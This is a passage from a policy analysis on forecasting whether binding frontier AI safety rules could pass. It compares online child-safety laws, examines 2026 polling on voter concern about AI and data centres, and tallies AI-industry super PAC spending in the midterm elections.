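Identifiable victims helped all four successful measures, but KOSA had them too. Parents whose children had died by suicide after online bullying campaigned for it and attended its hearings. Large companies either stopped resisting the two successful American bills or never resisted them much. The Internet Association, which then represented Google and Facebook, endorsed the Senate's trafficking bill in November 2017 after its sponsors narrowed it, and Backpage had few defenders left. Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act, which required them to remove images they mostly banned already.

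KOSA would affect how the largest platforms design their products. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it, but Meta and the main trade groups did not. A binding rule on frontier developers is closer to KOSA in this respect. An AI bill aimed at one disreputable company, or at conduct that every big developer already forbids, should pass more easily, but that would be weak evidence that a licensing requirement could pass too.

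Britain and Australia acted against companies' wishes. The British government published its plans in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. The campaign for it drew heavily on the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online. Australia's parliament passed its ban on social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, about a week after ministers introduced it. A YouGov poll had found 77 per cent support. The ban took effect in December 2025, after the next election, so politicians could claim credit for it before voters experienced any inconvenience.

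### How leaders stop a bill without a vote

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, few of whom could point to anything they had lost. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for two days, but it has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

A privacy bill cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2022, by 53 to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented a California district, said the bill gave Californians less protection than their state's own privacy law. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Neither chamber voted on the bill. In June 2024 the House committee was about to consider another privacy bill when its chair cancelled the meeting.

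State laws pushed the chemical industry to seek a federal one, and they have done the same with technology companies. But they also give a state's representatives a law of their own to protect. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), 22 states now have privacy laws. The latest Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, would override all state laws related to its provisions and would not let individuals sue. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill because it would limit what the state could do.

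Leaders who let such bills die without a vote take little blame, because voters can rarely tell who was responsible. Even if they could, only people in the leader's own district or state could vote against that leader. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* reported in September 2024 that House Republican leaders were stalling KOSA after technology companies criticized it. The leaders said they feared it would suppress conservative content. The bill expired in January 2025 without a House floor vote, so none of them had to vote against a child safety bill.

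Organised victims can make inaction more visible. CT Mirror describes a rally in May 2026 at which mothers whose children had died chanted "Mark it up" at Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, until he promised to bring the reintroduced bill to a committee vote. Three months later the committee approved it without opposition. Cruz already supported the bill, though, and the chant might have achieved less with a chair who opposed it.

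A single senator's objection can also spare the others blame for a bill's failure. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent on 30 September 2026, just before it left for the midterm elections, and that Rand Paul objected. The objection can hardly have surprised Blumenthal, because Paul's speech repeated almost word for word the opening of one printed in the Congressional Record (2024) two years earlier. By then the bill had 76 co-sponsors, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), well over the 60 votes needed to end debate. Paul could block unanimous consent, but he could not stop the bill from passing by a regular vote if its supporters held together. The Senate's leaders had not set aside time for that vote, and Paul did not face voters again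 until 2028.

### How both chambers can support a cause and pass nothing

In 2026 the House voted on a different bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Unlike the Senate bill, it has no duty of care and does not cover eating disorders, depression or anxiety. It passed by 267 to 117 on 29 June under a fast procedure that needs two thirds of those voting, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). That threshold was 256 votes, so the bill had 11 to spare.

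A week earlier, Blumenthal had called the House text "dead in the Senate", MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported. House members who voted yes could therefore expect the Senate to stop the bill, much as senators in 2024 could expect the House to stop theirs. Members of both chambers can now tell parents that they supported online safety but the other chamber would not cooperate.

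Some of the disagreement is sincere. The House drafters left out the duty of care partly because they doubted it would survive in court. The chair of the House committee, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, also made concessions to each other. The committee had passed an earlier version on party lines in March, and to win over Democrats, Guthrie added privacy protections and let states pass stricter laws. Members who only wanted to take a position could have kept the March version and blamed the Democrats for opposing it.

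A sponsor can drop a contested measure from one bill to help it advance and still propose that measure in another. In September 2026 Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, removed an under-16 social media ban from her own bill so that a House subcommittee would approve it. The remaining text would require parents' consent before platforms could process children's data, starting 18 months after enactment. Houchin said she wanted to "legislate where consensus exists" (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). Later that month she introduced a separate bill containing the ban. Voters may hear more about the second bill, but a forecaster should judge the first, which is advancing.

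Popular bills also attract people who want to trade their support for something else. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA, age checks and protection against deepfakes if Congress would block state AI laws. The House deal left out AI preemption, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Children's safety bills still matter for forecasting frontier AI rules, since one of them could end up weakening state AI laws.

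Companies also offered changes of their own. Meta introduced stricter default settings for teenagers on Instagram in September 2024, the day before a House committee took up KOSA. In August 2026 it settled lawsuits by 47 state attorneys general for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Jackson's *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026). Meta agreed to verify ages and to set a default two-hour limit for teenagers, though only for ten years. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) notes that the deal contains no duty of care and binds no other company.

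Members of both parties in Congress treated the settlement as a reason to go further, though it could have given them an excuse to stop. Two months later nearly every state attorney general asked Congress for a law, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. Meta may now have less reason to resist one, because it has to bear costs its rivals can avoid. Still, by mid-November neither chamber had passed the other's bill.

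### Signs that legislators intend to finish

Anyone trying to tell position taking from a serious attempt to legislate can start with steps that cost legislators something.

| | FOSTA | Take It Down Act | Privacy bill, 2022 | KOSA, 2024 | Children's bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion bill in the other chamber | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, a rival version |
| Committee vote | Yes | Yes | House only | Both, on different texts | Both, on different texts |
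| Agreed text on preemption and liability | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Floor time | Both chambers | Both chambers | Neither | Senate only | House only |
| Became law | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not by mid-November |

Companion bills and committee votes are weak signs that a bill will become law, because some bills that failed also had them. A single member can introduce a companion bill with little work. The lack of a committee vote is more informative, since a bill that has cleared no committee by the last months of a Congress probably has little chance unless leaders attach it to another bill.

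Floor time in both chambers matches the outcome in all five cases, but by the time a forecaster sees it, the bill has nearly passed. Agreement on the text appears earlier, so it is the most useful of these signs. Agreement on preemption and liability matters most because those clauses determine what companies pay and who can make them pay it. On the KIDS Act, the two sides disagreed about what the text meant. Pallone said that states could still impose a duty of care, while Cantwell said that the bill would help companies get lawsuits against them thrown out. If sponsors in the two chambers still describe a clause in opposite ways, they have not finished negotiating. Five cases is a small sample, and they were chosen partly because they are well known, so the pattern needs checking against less famous bills.

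Enforcement funding is a poor predictor of whether a bill will pass, since FOSTA and the Take It Down Act both became law without giving enforcers new funds. It is a better sign of whether legislators want the law to work. Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, lets the regulator, Ofcom, recover its costs from platforms.

Legislators' willingness to make small sacrifices for a bill can also be a sign that it will become law. When the Senate committee took up KOSA in August 2026, Dan Sullivan of Alaska withdrew an amendment after its leaders asked for a clean bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. He gave up a chance to claim credit so that the bill could move. Inclusion in legislation that Congress feels bound to pass is a stronger sign. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online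 safety legislation* that by November a measure to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms was in a package of changes to the Senate's annual defence bill. A separate bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate in January, but the House had not acted on it.

### What the critics got right

The main objection to these laws is that companies facing liability will remove lawful speech to be safe. The response to FOSTA partly supports this. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk its other services. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online, and about 72 per cent reported greater economic instability after the law and the loss of Backpage. Their sample was self-selected, and the survey can't separate the two causes.

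There is also doubt about whether FOSTA was needed. Federal authorities seized Backpage five days before the president signed the law, using powers they already had. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence only once. It also reported that the market had moved to sites based abroad, which made investigations harder. An appeals court upheld the law in 2023 but read it narrowly.

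Critics of the Take It Down Act worry about false complaints, since platforms have only 48 hours to check them and the Act sets no penalty for making one. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Platforms' duty to remove content began only in May 2026, so its effects are much less certain than FOSTA's.

In Britain, age checks for pornography and other material harmful to children began in July 2025 under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom found that daily use of virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location and so avoid the checks, roughly doubled and then partly fell back. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act. In October the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their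 age. Privacy groups had warned of such leaks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects the KIDS Act to push American platforms towards similar checks, although the bill doesn't explicitly require them.

Australia's government said in January 2026 that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The figure suggests that companies were complying, but it does not measure how many children had opened new accounts or borrowed someone else's, or whether children were happier.

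These objections changed bills before passage much more than they changed laws already in force. In 2022, a year before the Online Safety Act passed, British ministers dropped its duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, after members of their own party objected on free-speech grounds. House Republicans left the duty of care out of their version of KOSA. But the British government refused to repeal its Act in response to the petition, and Congress has left FOSTA in place for eight years. Sex workers have little political influence, and a member who voted to repeal FOSTA could expect advertisements accusing them of helping traffickers. Legislators would find it easier to weaken or repeal a frontier AI rule, because the people it inconvenienced would include many ordinary customers and employers, and few voters would think badly of a member for taking their side.

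## Measuring how much voters care about AI risk

Legislators who weaken a frontier AI rule will lose votes over it only if enough people care, and polls seem to conflict on whether they do. In NBC News's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). A week later Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Both figures can be right because the two pollsters measured different things.

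### Four things a poll can measure

Most polls measure which side people take on an issue. Pollsters can also measure how strongly people hold that view, how important they think the issue is, and whether it changes their vote. Only a changed vote helps a legislator win elections, and it is the hardest of these to measure.

| Measure | Wording that suits it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Favour or oppose, after a neutral description | A flattering or alarming description moves the answer |
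| Intensity | Strongly or somewhat in favour, somewhat or strongly opposed | People can feel strongly about something they never vote on |
| Importance | Choose the single biggest issue, or rate each issue separately | One choice hides every issue but the first, while ratings let people call everything important |
| Effect on the vote | Ask whether the issue affected the vote at all, and only then how much, or offer two candidates who disagree about it | People misjudge their own reasons, and two invented candidates leave out party and other issues |

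More voters can favour a policy than oppose it even when its opponents feel more strongly. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), carried out in May, found that 49 per cent favoured a new data centre in their community and 40 per cent opposed one. But 22 per cent strongly opposed it and only 16 per cent strongly favoured it, so a mayor who looked only at the totals might approve a data centre and lose votes. The question described data centres as the systems behind remote work, telehealth and streaming. Six months later, 76 per cent of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their community. Opposition grew in between, but the favourable description in the May survey probably explains part of the difference.

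Questions about which issues matter most vary even more. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the country's biggest issue from a list of 16. Pew Research Center (2026) gave registered voters no list and asked which one issue they most wanted to hear congressional candidates discuss. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, let midterm voters choose five issues. Few people choose AI when they can name only one issue, because most of those who worry about it worry more about prices.

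### How 56 per cent and 1 per cent can both be right

Voters in the NBC poll rated each issue separately. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90 per cent of them, the cost of living for 89, the war with Iran for 74, immigration enforcement for 73, and AI and data centres for 56. On average, voters rated nearly four of these five issues that highly. A voter could call AI a major factor and still consider the other four more important.

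Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" implies that Cygnal's voters chose from a list. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), a year before the election, inflation and the economy came top with only 23 per cent, and healthcare had 14 per cent. Shares that small are typical when each person may name only one concern, in which case an issue that every voter ranked second would score zero.

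NBC's own polling produced both kinds of answer. A few weeks before its exit poll, only 3 per cent of voters said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Other surveys fit the same pattern. About a quarter of voters in the Associated Press's AP Voter Poll called AI data centres "crucial", close to NBC's 23 per cent. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so chance can't explain the gap between a quarter and 1 per cent. Xu, Tang and Smedley's *The Receipts* (2026) reports that when Navigator asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose their top five issues, 60 per cent included inflation. AI was not among the six leading issues, the sixth of which drew 30 per cent.

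An experiment in late October measured how much question wording affects the results. The polling firm TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 per cent reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the poll and would presumably prefer that voters didn't care, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. The 57 per cent is almost identical to NBC's figure, which suggests that NBC's would also have been lower if voters had first been asked whether the issue influenced their vote.

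Even 33 per cent is probably too high, because people often give reasons for a vote they would have cast anyway. In the CBS exit poll, 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but those who did still mostly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some may have had no reason to switch, since many Republican candidates had also turned against data centres.

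All these questions also mix different concerns about AI, which makes them less useful for forecasting safety rules. NBC's pollsters, for example, combined AI with data centres in one item, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI gave the same answer.

### What voters want and whom they trust

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults about AI between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent thought too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same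 of protecting workers.

With a margin of error of 2.9 points, these answers leave little doubt about which way opinion leans. They are weak evidence of how much people care, because respondents could give every goal the highest rating without choosing between them.

Neither party has persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, a gap well within the margin of error, while 39 per cent trusted neither. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) had put the parties at 18 and 20 per cent the previous December. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. A party gains little by drawing attention to an issue on which voters don't prefer it. Still, the 39 per cent who trust neither party might reward the first one to convince them,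 and leaders who believe that have a reason to want a law their party can take credit for.

### Whether the alarms of September changed anything

In September 2026, warnings from inside the AI companies put the danger of advanced AI in the news for weeks. The best way to measure their effect would be to ask similar people an identical question before and after. It is hard to construct a series back to 2023 on how important voters think AI is, because pollsters didn't usually offer AI as an answer. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which covers competitive House districts, didn't include AI in its list until May 2026, and the results since then come from different lists.

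| Date in 2026 | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Top priority for Congress, in competitive districts | AI 1% |
| September | Issues they cared about, from 13 | AI last |
| October | Most important issue facing the country (NBC) | AI data centres 3% |
| Late October | Most important issue in their vote, from 15 (TrueDot) | Data centres 3%, in 14th place |
| November | What drove their vote (Cygnal) | AI 1% |

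The September result comes from a poll of 1,502 registered voters that Gold described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). A new organisation founded by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores had lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry targeted him. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but they put it at the bottom of the list.

The lists differ too much for a change of one or two points to be meaningful. But if the alarms had made AI a leading concern, it should have risen well above 3 per cent by November, and it did not. At the end of October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 2026).

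The effect on opinion is less clear, because the public was already worried. Pew found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and 50 per cent two years later. AP-NORC's 64 per cent in late September is higher than the half who told Bores's pollsters earlier that month that AI was moving too fast, but the polls used different samples and questions. Some of the hardening in opinion clearly came earlier. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) reports that opposition to nearby data centres grew among voters of all parties between January and July. An AP-NORC poll published in mid-September, covered by PBS News in *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also risen over the past year.

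The evidence is therefore consistent with a public that mostly agreed with the warnings before hearing them and kept voting on prices. Reason objects that 3 per cent is a lot for data centres, which hardly anyone would have named in 2024. That is fair, and 3 per cent of voters can decide a close race if the issue determines their choice. An issue can also become more important to voters without this showing up in a question that allows only one answer. In August, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) listed data centres among the forces shaping the midterm electorate, three months before AI came last in the firm's results. Forecasters who want early warning should track importance ratings as well as first choices, provided the pollster keeps the wording the same.

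### Making people choose between safety and innovation

Most polls let people ask for safety without giving anything up, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made respondents weigh it against innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, picked one from each pair and rated both. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying these features across many pairs, a method called a conjoint experiment, let the researchers separate the effect of each one.

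People picked proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44 per cent, a 12-point gap. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. People preferred safety-first proposals in all seven countries, although in China the difference was small enough that chance might explain it. The preference was among the strongest in the United States, where people also favoured government control over self-regulation. Respondents' choices depended on whether they saw AI as risky or unpredictable and expected it to affect them personally, but not on whether they were on the left or the right.

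Well-educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators mostly come from that group and spend much of their time with its members, so they may underestimate how much their constituents want safety rules.

The experiment can't show how anyone would vote. The proposals had no party label, and respondents who barely care about AI counted as much as those who care a lot. The scenarios concerned workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" covered much more than the dangers of frontier models. Respondents also read a balanced summary of benefits and risks beforehand, which voters won't get from an election campaign. To measure votes, researchers could vary candidates instead of proposals. They would give each candidate a party and positions on prices, healthcare and AI, then count how many people abandoned their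 own party over AI alone.

### Which worry a frontier rule would answer

People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be thinking of jobs, children, electricity bills or AI that nobody can control. Binding safety rules for frontier developers mainly address the last of these, along with criminal misuse of models.

| Worry | Evidence that people share it | What a frontier safety rule would do about it |
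|---|---|---|
| Jobs | About 8 in 10 Americans want the government to protect workers | Very little, since a safe model can still replace workers |
| Children | 77% of Australians backed the social media ban for under-16s | Little, unless the required tests cover how chatbots treat children |
| Electricity bills and data centres | 76% of US midterm voters opposed a data centre in their community | Very little |
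| Loss of control | About 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control | Directly address it |

Voters have acted most clearly against data centres, rejecting them in nearly every local ballot measure in November. Their opposition has little to do with frontier safety. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent said higher electricity bills, 15 per cent strain on the power grid and 13 per cent water use. Fifteen per cent said harms from AI, the only one of these worries that a frontier rule might address.

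Bills may not be the whole explanation either. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which people's support for a data centre depended most on whether they thought it would make their community a better place to live. This is compatible with TrueDot's finding, because TrueDot asked people for their reasons, while the Salata Institute looked at which beliefs best predicted their support. But "quality of life" is vague, and people who already dislike a project will probably say it would make life worse.

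Voters also oppose data centres more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 per cent to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 per cent opposed them in their own state and 65 per cent in their own town. A frontier model has no local site to oppose, so support for rules about it can't come from people's wish to protect the place where they live.

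The clearest sign that local data centres and frontier AI are separate issues for voters comes from President Trump's most committed supporters. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which about 55 per cent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 per cent wanted a pause. But 40 per cent opposed a data centre within ten miles of home, while 29 per cent supported one. A legislator with many such voters could oppose a local data centre, which would please more of them than it annoyed, and do nothing about frontier AI.

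Voters' feelings don't fit neatly into these categories. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the same Newsweek event as Buchanan that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than anger at any one thing AI was doing. In TrueDot's poll, 28 per cent said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who mentioned the data centres themselves. Sponsors of a safety rule could appeal to this sense of lost control by presenting the rule as a way to give the public a say. Their opponents could appeal to it equally well with a moratorium on data centres, whose effects voters can see.

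### Polls with a sponsor

Several of these figures come from groups with a stake in the results. Climate Power, a campaign group, publicised a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Such groups can keep disappointing polls private, so the results they publish are likely to be favourable.

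Question design can also help a sponsor. In Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), voters chose between a progressive and a conservative position on each issue. They favoured more regulation against AI's risks by 48 points (74 per cent to 26 if everyone picked a side) and guardrails to stop data centres raising energy costs by 50 points. But almost every progressive position on the list won by a wide margin, which suggests the wording helped those positions. People with no real opinion also had to choose a position.

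Message tests are the least useful for forecasting, because they measure what people think after hearing one side. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) found that net support for data centres rose 31 points after voters heard that modern ones recycle their water. In a real campaign, opponents would quickly answer that claim. But the size of the shift does show that many people hold their views weakly.

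A poll result is more credible when it goes against its sponsor's interests. Bores's organisation wants voters to care about AI, but its own poll ranked AI last of 13 issues. OpenAI has the opposite interest, so the 3 per cent in the TrueDot poll would be suspect on its own, but NBC found the same share that month.

### From support to votes

A forecaster can estimate how many votes a rule would change by starting with everyone who supports it and removing those whose vote it won't change. In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, 70 per cent support a frontier safety rule. Their representative won by 3 points, or 9,000 votes, and has just voted against the rule. Each voter who switches to the rival cuts the margin by two votes, so 4,500 switches would erase the lead. Each percentage in the table applies to the people remaining from the row above.

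| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the rule | 210,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| Care enough for it to affect their vote | 3%: 6,300 | 10%: 21,000 | 25%: 52,500 |
| Notice how the representative voted | 10%: 630 | 20%: 4,200 | 50%: 26,250 |
| Would switch to the rival because of it | 10%: 63 | 10%: 420 | 20%: 5,250 |
| **Change in the margin** | **0.04 points** | **0.3 points** | **3.5 points** |

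The share of voters who care ranges from the 3 per cent who ranked data centres as their top issue to the quarter who called them crucial. The other percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The representative keeps the seat in the first two columns and loses it in the third, although support for the rule is the same in every column.

Campaigners would therefore move more votes by getting more people to notice the representative's vote than by raising support. In the middle column, raising support from 70 to 90 per cent would move only another 120 votes, while raising the share who notice from 20 to 60 per cent would move another 840. A recorded vote and well-aimed advertising could raise that share.

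The high column is hard to believe. Its 5,250 switchers are 1.75 per cent of all voters. Navigator found that about 6 per cent of midterm voters had backed Trump in 2024 and then voted Democratic in the 2026 landslide, for all reasons combined. A single vote on AI would have to cause more than a quarter as much switching. A figure near the middle column is more plausible for most districts in late 2026. That column puts C, the immediate credit in the payoff formula, at only 420 votes, compared with 1,500 in the earlier example of a marginal seat.

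The table also leaves out people who oppose the rule. If 20 per cent of the district opposed it and behaved like the supporters in the middle column, the representative would gain 120 votes from them, leaving a net loss of 300. Opponents who stood to lose money or jobs would probably care more and follow the issue more closely. Some voters on either side might also stay at home instead of switching, which changes the margin by one vote each instead of two.

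### Voters who follow their politicians

The calculation assumes that people form a view on AI and then judge politicians by it. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that the order is often reversed. Lenz compared interviews with the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over whether workers should be able to invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As voters learned where the candidates stood, few switched to the one who agreed with them, and many adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred.

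This makes the November exit polls harder to interpret. CBS found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats. The issue may have drawn people to the party, or Democrats may have picked up the view from their own politicians. To tell which, pollsters would have to interview the same voters repeatedly over several months, because a single poll records each person's views only once.

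Current support for AI regulation may also depend on the parties not having taken clear sides. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported a February POLITICO poll in which views of data centres swung when the question linked them to Trump. If Trump keeps calling the alarm over AI a hoax and other Republican leaders join in, the share of Republicans who think AI is developing too quickly, now 54 per cent, could shrink. A Republican legislator who votes against a safety rule might then lose even fewer votes than the table suggests, because some supporters would change their minds about the rule and still vote for the legislator.

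Trump promoted data centres throughout 2026, but most Republicans still didn't want one in their community. People seem less willing to take a leader's word about something they expect to see from the road or pay for in their electricity bill. A frontier safety rule is much more remote from daily life, so party leaders can probably change opinion on it more easily. Republican support for such a rule is therefore likely to be less stable than Republican opposition to data centres, and forecasters should recheck it whenever a party leader takes a firm position on a bill.

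Lenz also found that voters do judge politicians on performance, such as how the economy has done. After a serious AI disaster, officeholders could therefore lose the votes of people who had never formed an opinion about AI rules but thought the government had failed to protect them.

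## Weighing campaign money against votes in the 2026 US elections

Few voters chose a candidate because of AI in 2026, but legislators who support a frontier safety rule have to consider who might pay to defeat them. In the payoff formula, this risk is part of M, the votes lost to opponents' money and to claims about jobs. AI companies and their investors spent more than in any previous election, and they funded both sides of the argument over safety rules.

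### Who pays for a rule and who gains

James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorts regulatory politics into four kinds by whether a rule's benefits and costs each fall on a small group or spread over many people. Small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise, while people who each stand to gain or lose a little usually don't.

| Kind | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
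| Client politics | Concentrated | Spread | A tariff that protects one industry |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Spread | Concentrated | Car safety standards |
| Interest-group politics | Concentrated | Concentrated | A labour law that helps unions at employers' expense |
| Majoritarian politics | Spread | Spread | State pensions funded by a general payroll tax |

Businesses usually get the policies they want in client politics, because nobody organises against them. In entrepreneurial politics, they can expect to stop a rule unless someone campaigns for the scattered majority, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

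A frontier safety rule looks like a case of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, since a few developers would pay for it and the whole public would benefit. State legislators such as Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California have acted as the entrepreneurs, as Nader did. But Anthropic, which would itself have to obey such rules, is paying to support them. If it expects an advantage over its rivals, the benefits are partly concentrated too, and this is interest-group politics. If it is acting out of concern about the technology, the politics are still entrepreneurial, but the entrepreneurs have an unusually rich backer. Either way, the rule's supporters can afford advertisements, which the scattered beneficiaries Wilson described normally can't.

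Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business usually wins when voters pay little attention to an issue, and that its advantage shrinks once many voters care. The book compared the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted while voters weren't paying attention. Legislators relied on the managers' expertise and had little reason to defy them.

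Voters' low interest in frontier AI should therefore favour developers, but Culpepper's argument doesn't predict which developers will win when they disagree. It applies best to anything they all want, which might include a long delay before a rule takes effect. It also implies that fighting in public is risky for a business, because the fight may interest voters.

### Money on both sides

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The best-known network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and favors light regulation and a single national standard. One of its arms, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors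 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

Public First wants stronger safeguards and has a similar structure, with Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

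The networks disagree most about preemption. Leading the Future says it supports a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", so a legislator who voted for some binding federal rules would not necessarily become its target.

Smaller groups attacked candidates for their ties to the AI industry. The Guardrails Alliance, funded by AI company employees and by unions of teachers and professors, wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic campaign veterans, attacked Republicans over their records on AI. These groups put AI at the centre of their advertisements, but Curi (2026) observed in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two big networks largely left it out. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one American Mission advertisement that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned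 AI. Leaving AI out makes sense if the aim is to gain a grateful member of Congress without drawing voters' attention to the issue, the strategy that follows from Culpepper's theory.

Published totals differ because they count different things. The tracker Tech Influence Watch recorded $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using another tracker on 6 November, reported $72.3 million. Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million of that, about 60 per cent more than the $27.9 million spent by groups that favour lighter ones. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, much of which they had not spent.

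Trackers also have to decide which groups belong to the industry, and some money is hard to follow. In *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny summarises Sledge's analysis and says that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Totals for Congress also leave out state elections, where AI super PACs were active too, as Chenoweth reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). This matters because states have passed all the American frontier AI laws so far.

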